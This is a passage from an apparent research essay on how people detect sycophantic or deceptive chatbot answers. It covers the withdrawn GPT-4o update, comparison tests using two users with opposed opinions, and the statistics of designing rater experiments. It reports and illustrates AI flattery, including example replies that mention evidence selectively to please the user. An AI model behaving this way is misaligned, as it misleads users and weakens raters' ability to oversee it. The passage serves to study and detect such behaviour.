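Excluding ties, the more validating response won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The 59% is close to the 58% the formula gave for a user who goes by trust, but this is partly luck, because the responses in many of these pairs differ only slightly in how validating they are, and most pairs contain no deliberately flattering answer.

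People often had good reason to prefer the validating response. For valid factual claims, they preferred it by more than 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The worrying cases are those where the user was wrong. In Chatbot Arena, where users judge answers to their own messages, the preference was strongest for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, at +23.4 points. For the same kind of claims, the margin was +3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

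Community Alignment is the best evidence here that people sometimes prefer the honest answer. When users made unsupported claims about themselves, its annotators favoured the less validating response by 7.7 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues included any category with more than 100 comparisons. With only about 100, the margin could easily be off by seven points, so the small negative figures may be chance, though the +23.4 is less likely to be.

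The datasets also differ in their questions, the models that wrote the responses and how the annotators understood their task. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a Chatbot Arena voter may choose a personal favourite, while a Community Alignment annotator may think more explicitly about values. They conclude that it is too broad to say human feedback teaches models to flatter because people like agreement. Their evidence supports that conclusion, though even a modest preference for agreement can matter if training keeps rewarding it.

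### The GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, partly because the update gave such preferences too much weight. The update, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began restoring the earlier version on 28 April.

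Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users. Such tests record thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. The results suggested that users liked the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend a long time with each new model, felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

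OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the problem. One was a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable responses. In its first statement, which Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

This is weaker evidence about side-by-side comparison than it may seem. OpenAI does not report the side-by-side results separately, so the approval could have come mainly from ratings of single responses. Users were also asked what they preferred, not which model was flattering them. The episode does show that a model can do well in user tests and still be so sycophantic that the company withdraws it within days.

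The testers may have had an advantage because they saw more replies. It is hard to fault one warm reply to a worried user without seeing that the model replies warmly to everyone, whatever they propose. A user who compares two responses to her own message sees only one instance of this pattern.

### Asking someone else to judge

An outsider who reads the supplement user's message and both answers has not spent a month taking supplements and has no need to defend that choice, so the outsider may find the honest answer less irritating and the compliment more obvious. The Reddit users who judged the disputes in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were also outsiders, and they decided that the person who had asked was in the wrong.

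People can lose this advantage just by imagining that they are that person. Participants who did this and read an approving reply rated themselves about 5.3 out of 7 for being in the right, compared with about 3.3 for those who read a disapproving reply. The effect was twice as large as in the live chats, although nobody's own behaviour was in question. The crowdworkers for HH-RLHF also only pretended to have written the requests, and their overall preference for validation was slightly stronger than that of real users on Chatbot Arena. Asking raters to put themselves in the user's place, as evaluators often do, is sensible for learning what users will like but may be wrong for detecting flattery.

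An answer that flatters the user can also flatter an outside rater who shares the user's habits or opinions. A rater who takes the same supplement has the same reason as the user to dislike the honest answer. On gun control or abortion, nearly every rater will agree with some users and disagree with others. Given what Rathje and colleagues found, such a rater would probably see an answer that agrees with a like-minded user as unbiased.

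However, an outsider doesn't know the user's history and may mistake appropriate sympathy for flattery. The experts Ye and colleagues surveyed were knowledgeable outsiders, and they rated subtle deference to the person as close to neutral. No experiment described here showed the same honest and flattering answers to both the user and an outsider, so the size of the outsider's advantage is unknown.

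### One model, two users

The second answer does not have to be honest. An evaluator can send the same model two messages that differ only in the user's opinion and compare the replies side by side. For example, one user might believe the anxiety supplement works, while the other thinks it is useless.

| User's opinion | Reply from a sycophantic model | Reply from an honest model |
|---|---|---|
| It works | "Your experience fits the research. Three separate trials found that it reduces anxiety." | "The evidence is weak. Three small trials found a modest benefit, but a much larger one found none." |
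| It is useless | "You are right to be doubtful. By far the largest trial found no benefit." | "Your doubts are reasonable. Three small trials found a modest benefit, but a much larger one found none." |

Each of the sycophantic replies is accurate about the trials it mentions, so a rater who saw only one would find little to object to. A rater who sees both can tell that the model mentions the large trial only to the person who will welcome it, even without knowing the research or having an honest answer for comparison. Each reply also includes the evidence that the other omits, so the rater can see what was left out.

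Repeating the believer's message would probably just bring more flattery, but reversing the opinion turns the model's consistency into evidence against it.

The method suits personal disputes particularly well, since the rater doesn't have to decide who was right. One of Cheng and colleagues' examples is a user who kept someone waiting out of spite. An evaluator could rewrite the message so that the person who waited tells the same story. If the behaviour is described as understandable in the answer to the first user and cruel in the answer to the second, the model's answers favour whoever is asking. The facts must stay the same in both versions, because two real people in a quarrel would describe it differently, and different advice could then be justified.

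Some differences between replies are harmless. The honest model in the table opens differently for the sceptic because his doubts are reasonable, and it might tell the believer that she could feel calmer for other reasons. The rater has to compare the evidence and conclusions and ignore the polite remarks. This is fairly easy when replies describe films as both "longer" and "shorter", but harder when two replies cite the same trials and weigh them differently.

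Models also vary from one reply to the next, so one pair of replies can suggest sycophancy, but several pairs are much better evidence. Suppose a sycophantic model mentions the large trial in two of every ten replies to believers and nine of every ten to sceptics. The trial would be missing from the believer's reply and present in the sceptic's in 72% of pairs. A careless model that mentions the trial in half of its replies, whoever is asking, would produce the same pattern in 25% of pairs.

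A model that tells everyone the supplement works will pass this test, because its answer is wrong but not sycophantic. The test can also miss flattery prompted by something other than the message. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. If a chatbot remembers that its user likes herbal remedies, pretending to be a sceptic for one message may not be enough to change its answer.

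The fault here lies in the difference between the two replies, so the rater can't pick out one as sycophantic, as in a mixed pair. The natural question is instead whether the model changed its account to suit the user. Because a rater can answer no, the judgment again depends on the rater's criterion and is open to the truth bias that a forced choice removes. A rater who tends to give models the benefit of the doubt can explain away the missing trial as a matter of emphasis.

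A flattered user who sees that the model gave a sceptic the opposite answer might still wrongly conclude that it was honest with her and pandered to him. So an outsider is probably the better judge here too, preferably one with no opinion about the supplement.

### Users who run their own comparisons

Some people have devised their own versions of these comparisons. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written between July and December 2025 on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum. They read cases closely to learn how users recognise sycophancy.

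Many users noticed stock praise at the start of replies. Others compared ChatGPT's answer with one from Claude, Gemini, a search engine or a book, and some found that another chatbot criticised work that ChatGPT had praised. Users also compared different releases of ChatGPT. One person who relied on it for a startup proposed ideas they knew were weak, and it still supported those ideas. A few users pretended to be someone else, which is close to the test with two opposed users. Others noticed that the answer depended on how they phrased the question.

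Submitting a deliberately bad idea is probably the most convincing of these checks, because the user already knows what an honest reply should contain. Comparisons between platforms are harder to interpret. The more critical chatbot may be more honest or just harsher, and a user looking for flattery may believe the ruder one. One user complained that ChatGPT kept reversing itself on subjects from dental care to cars and took this as a sign that it tended to agree with the user, but a chatbot that was simply unreliable would also contradict itself.

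Noshin and colleagues studied what users said they had done but did not check whether the users were right. People who post about sycophancy have also already noticed it, so we can't tell from the posts how many others missed it. Forum users dealing with trauma, poor mental health or isolation often sought affirming replies for emotional support, so they have little reason to look for a second answer that might disagree.

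## Designing a comparison test and reading its result

A test of side-by-side comparison would show people the same answers one at a time and in pairs, and ask them which are deceptive. The researchers know in advance which ones are, so they can check people's verdicts, which users who compare chatbots on their own usually can't do.

### The same answers in three formats

For each question, the researchers need two honest answers in different words and two deceptive ones. In the single format, a rater sees one of the four and decides whether it is deceptive. In the paired format, the rater sees two of them without labels. In the labelled format, the rater sees one answer marked as honest and judges a second answer next to it. The second answer has to be honest half the time, which is why each question needs two honest answers. If it were always deceptive, raters could score 100% without reading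 anything.

Each rater can work in all three formats but should see each question only once. Otherwise, someone who learned about the large supplement trial from a pair would remember it when judging the three-trials answer alone. The researchers can rotate the questions so that every answer appears in every format, with different people seeing it in each.

Half of the raters get a detection question and the other half a preference question. Nobody gets both, because looking for deception would put people on guard for the rest of the session. When raters see only one answer, the preference question could be whether they would rely on it.

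Every answer also needs a plain and a persuasive version with the same facts and the same degree of uncertainty. Mixed pairs then come in four kinds: both answers are plain, both are persuasive, only the deceptive one is persuasive, or only the honest one is.

If each answer in a pair is equally likely to be honest or deceptive, half of the pairs will be mixed, a quarter will contain two honest answers and a quarter two deceptive ones. Half of all answers are then deceptive, as in the other formats. The honest pairs also measure the effect of tone by itself. If raters accuse the plain answer in these pairs more often than the persuasive one, they are responding to the wording. Bi, Lee and O'Mahony (2015), in *A Thurstonian Model and Statistical Inference for the 2-Alternative Choice Test*, similarly add "placebo pairs", which contain no real difference, to consumer product tests to estimate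 people's response bias.

Raters should have the same reading time per answer, for example 90 seconds for one answer and 180 for two. But a rater with a pair can spend most of the 180 seconds on whichever answer looks suspicious. A small extra group should therefore judge single answers with 180 seconds each. If this group does as well as the raters with pairs, the pair raters' improvement over the 90-second group may come from the extra time.

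### Letting raters say "neither"

If some pairs contain two honest answers or two deceptive ones, raters need four possible replies: left, right, neither and both. Each reply gives a separate verdict on each answer, so researchers can count correct and false accusations as they do for single judgements. They can then ask anyone who replies "neither" or "both" which answer seems more suspicious, so that they also have a forced choice for every mixed pair.

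Many studies offer only "left", "right" and "no difference". "No difference" does not mean that neither answer is deceptive, because raters may also choose it when both are equally deceptive. The option still helps separate raters' ability to tell the answers apart from their guessing habits. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, assume that people subtract one impression from the other and are undecided when the difference falls between two limits. If undecided raters have to guess and tend to pick the same side, forced-choice results reflect that habit as well as their ability. The limits may also be lopsided, for example if a rater needs less evidence to accuse the answer on the right. Random order spreads this bias evenly over honest and deceptive answers but does not remove it, so García-Pérez and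 Alcalá-Quintana recommend analysing the two orders separately.

Christensen, Lee and Brockhoff, in *R-companion to: Estimation of the Thurstonian model for the 2-AC protocol*, show how to calculate d′ from three-way replies. Suppose that in 100 mixed pairs, raters accuse the deceptive answer 60 times, accuse the honest one 20 times and see no difference 20 times. If *a* is the share of accusations against the honest answer (0.2), *b* is that share plus the undecided replies (0.4), and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, then

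d′ = −[z(a) + z(b)] / √2 = 0.77

Ignoring the undecided replies would leave 60 correct choices out of 80, or 75%, for which the forced-choice formula would give a d′ of 0.95, which is too high. Splitting them evenly gives 0.74, which is close to the correct value. In a taste test with salt solutions, *Corroborating the 2-AFC and 2-AC Thurstonian models* (2004) found an average d′ of 1.66 with a forced choice and 1.54 with a "no difference" option, so the two formats can give similar results once researchers convert the scores to d′.

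Ignoring undecided replies is riskier when one format produces more of them. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, reports "Not sure" replies separately and leaves them out of d′, so its d′ describes only the cases in which people felt able to decide. If seeing two answers made raters unsure about the hardest cases, leaving those cases out could make comparison look helpful even if it had not improved their judgment. Researchers should at least report how many raters were unsure in each format.

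### Putting the formats on one scale

Raw percentages from single and forced-choice judgements are not comparable, because the same ability produces a higher score in a forced choice. If unbiased raters are right 60% of the time in both formats, their sensitivity (d′) is 0.51 for single answers but only 0.36 for pairs. They did worse with pairs, where a d′ of 0.51 would have given them a score of 64%. *Retrieval tasks differentially influence memory for object features* also uses d′ to check whether people's higher accuracy in one kind of memory test came from sensitivity or a better guessing strategy.

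The researchers should also report the criterion, since a rise in the number of lies caught can have two very different causes:

| | Deceptive answers accused | Honest answers accused | d′ | Criterion, relative to the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answers | 48% | 39% | 0.23 | 0.16 above |
| Pairs, raters only more suspicious | 60% | 51% | 0.23 | 0.14 below |
| Pairs, raters better at telling answers apart | 60% | 39% | 0.53 | 0.01 above |

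These figures are hypothetical, apart from the first row, which is close to Bond and DePaulo's averages for human liars.

In a forced choice, "criterion" can instead mean a bias towards choosing one of two intervals, as it does in *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), a study of whether people can tell human replies from a chatbot's. This is a useful check on position bias, but it does not measure suspicion. To measure suspicion, the researchers need to let people answer "neither" or "both".

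One way to check the scoring is to change only how suspicious the raters are. *Represented but misread* (2026) did this with language models that judged whether texts were written by AI. It told them that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were AI-written, which should change their bias but not their sensitivity (d′). If the stated share rose from 20% to 80%, a judge who used this information perfectly would put the odds that a given text was AI-written 16 times higher. If the d′ of human raters changed a lot after a similar instruction, the bell-curve model would probably be a poor fit. In the main experiment, raters in every format should get the same information about how common deception is.

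A rater who accuses all ten deceptive answers has a hit rate of 100%, which makes d′ infinite. *Socially fluent AI* avoids this by adding 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of answers, so ten out of ten becomes 95.5%, and it adjusts false accusations the same way. The equal-variance assumption behind d′ may also fail, as it did in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, which compared yes-or-no and forced-choice tasks and had to use a different measure of sensitivity. Asking raters how confident they are in each verdict would provide the graded ratings needed to test this assumption.

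### What different results would mean

If d′ rises with a labelled reference but not in unlabelled pairs, raters can probably use the differences between answers but don't know which one to believe. If d′ rises in pairs with matching wording but falls when only the deceptive answer is persuasive, comparison helps, but a persuasive tone can mislead raters.

The preference question shows whether better detection changes what people choose. One group of raters might find the three-trials answer more easily in pairs, while the other group still prefers it. Training on those preferences would keep rewarding deceptive answers, even though people could recognise them when asked.

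A higher d′ in pairs could come from a clue in the second answer or from cancelling shared noise. To separate these explanations, the researchers could ask raters to mark the passage in either answer that made them suspicious, or to type what they think is missing. If many raters who see pairs mention the fourth trial and almost none who see a single answer do, the honest answer evidently supplied the clue.

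### How many judgements, and of how many answers

Raters with a d′ of 0.24 would score 54.8% when judging answers one at a time and 56.7% when comparing them side by side. Even a reliable difference between these scores would therefore not show that comparison improved anyone's sensitivity. Detecting that difference would take roughly 10,000 judgements per condition for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, while detecting a difference between 55% and 65% would take about 370 per condition.

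A better target is a change in d′. Detecting a rise from 0.24 for single answers to 0.48 in forced choices takes about 1,300 judgements in each condition. Only half of the pairs in this design are mixed, so the paired condition would need about 2,600 pairs. A test on the raw percentages, 54.8% and 63.3%, would count the automatic gain from a forced choice as improvement, so it would seem to need only about 520 judgements per condition. For an effect of the same size, testing whether persuasive wording matters more in pairs than in single judgements takes about twice as many judgements per condition as comparing the two formats.

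All of these numbers are calculated as if every judgement were independent, which is false if the same people judge many answers and many people judge the same answer. In *The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size*, for example, Levine, Daiku and Masip (2021) used data from 50 people who each answered eight short questions about themselves, lying half the time, and judged one another's answers. Accuracy varied much more between speakers (a standard deviation of 8 points) than between judges (3 points).

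They then simulated smaller experiments by drawing from the 19,348 judgements. With 500 judges and one speaker, average accuracy varied by 6.2 points between simulations. With one judge and 500 speakers, it varied by 3.2 points, and with 20 of one and 25 of the other, it varied by 2.6 points. They recommend at least 500 judgements in total, and at least 20 speakers with 50 judges to keep results within ten points of the true average.

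If chatbot answers vary as much as these speakers did, an average over 20 answers would be uncertain by about 1.8 points, however many people judged them. That is nearly the whole gap between 54.8% and 56.7%. Using the same answers in every format removes much of this uncertainty, because an unusually obvious lie then raises the score in every format. The statistical model should still treat the raters and the answers as samples from larger groups, so that the conclusion applies beyond the answers tested.

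Using many different answers in the test is probably more important than using many different models. *Disentangling Person and Message Effects on Variation in Lie-Detection Judgments* separated the effects of messages and speakers in more than 45,000 judgements of human speakers. Messages differed in how easy they were to judge, which explained 21% of the variance, but speakers did not. However, one chatbot's answers may all mislead in the same way, so the test should include several models as well as many answers.

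The number of raters matters more for the criterion than for accuracy. In the data that Levine, Daiku and Masip used, judges varied slightly more than speakers in truth bias (9 points versus 8). A few unusually trusting raters could therefore distort the measured criterion even if they barely affected accuracy.

### When all the raters agree and are wrong

Comparison often makes raters more consistent. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (Wolfert, Kucherenko and colleagues, 2021), 100 people each judged how human-like an animated figure's gestures were, both by rating videos from 1 to 5 and by comparing them in pairs, with "equal" as an option. The reliability of an average over 12 people was 0.77 for pairs and 0.62 for ratings. Agreement between individuals was much lower, at 0.23 for pairs and 0.14 for ratings, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Nobody has an answer key for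 how human-like a gesture is, so these figures can't show that the more consistent judgements were more accurate.

Narimanzadeh and colleagues measured accuracy only with simulated raters. When those raters shared a prejudice, pairwise comparison produced smaller errors than majority voting but did not eliminate them. In their experiment with real people, raters compared 820 pairs of Twitter conversations and judged which conversation in each pair contained more disagreement. The researchers had no independent measure of disagreement, so they could not test whether comparison made those raters more accurate.

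Raters can agree completely about which answer is deceptive and all be wrong. Suppose ten people who don't know the research compare the honest answer about the anxiety supplement with the three-trials answer. The honest answer is hedged and mentions a large trial that the other doesn't, so all ten conclude that the chatbot made the trial up and pick the honest answer as the deceptive one.

Agreement also fails to reveal errors in less extreme cases. If each rater has a probability *p* of being right about a mixed pair, two independent raters in a forced choice agree with probability p² + (1−p)². This is 82% whether *p* is 90% or 10%. If half the pairs were easy, with raters right 95% of the time, and half were misleading, with raters right 5% of the time, two raters would agree on about 90% of the pairs, but their average accuracy would be 50%.

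Agreement among annotators suggests that they applied the instructions consistently, but the instructions or a shared assumption could still have led them all to the same mistake. Researchers sometimes conclude too much from agreement. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) reports that three annotators gave identical labels to 70 of 100 comparisons, and concludes that the labels are "objectively decidable rather than a matter of taste".

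The reply options also affect how often raters agree. *MindTailor* (2026) cites earlier research by Zheng and colleagues in which people agreed about 63% of the time when ties counted and 81% when they didn't. Raters may therefore seem more consistent without a tie option just because they have fewer ways to disagree. Low agreement is still a useful warning that the question is unclear or the answers are hard to tell apart, but checking whether the verdicts are right requires known correct labels.

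### When most answers are honest

Half of the answers in this experiment are deceptive, but in ordinary use the share is probably much lower. If it is 10% and an evaluator pairs answers at random, about 81 of every 100 pairs will contain two honest answers, 18 will contain one of each, and one will contain two deceptive answers.

In a forced choice, the rater must flag one answer in every pair as deceptive. With 57% accuracy on the 18 mixed pairs, about 10 of those flags will be correct. The flag in the one pair where both answers are deceptive is correct whichever answer the rater picks. That makes about 11 correct flags out of 100, barely better than the 10 expected from random guessing. Even a perfect rater would make only 19 correct flags, because the other 81 pairs contain no deceptive answer.

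A "neither" option lets raters avoid accusing either answer when both are honest. The table uses the bell-curve model and assumes that raters accuse an answer only if it seems more suspicious than the other by some minimum amount, which is larger for more cautious raters.

| Accuracy on mixed pairs in a forced choice | Reply options | Accusations per 100 pairs | Correct accusations | Share correct |
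|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | Forced choice | 100 | 11 | 11% |
| 57% | "Neither" for half of honest pairs | 50 | 6 | 12% |
| 57% | "Neither" for 90% of honest pairs | 10 | 1.4 | 14% |
| 90% | Forced choice | 100 | 17 | 17% |
| 90% | "Neither" for 90% of honest pairs | 15 | 6.5 | 45% |
| 100% | Forced choice | 100 | 19 | 19% |
| 100% | "Neither" for all honest pairs | 18 | 18 | 100% |

For the perfect rater, the option removes every false accusation, but the rater also misses the pair with two deceptive answers because neither looks more suspicious. The 90% rater also benefits greatly, although more than half of the accusations are still wrong. The option does little for the 57% rater, to whom two honest answers differ in apparent suspicion almost as much as an honest and a deceptive one do. When this rater is more cautious, they accuse fewer answers, but their accusations don't become much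 more reliable, and the most cautious version catches only 1.4 of the 20 deceptive answers.
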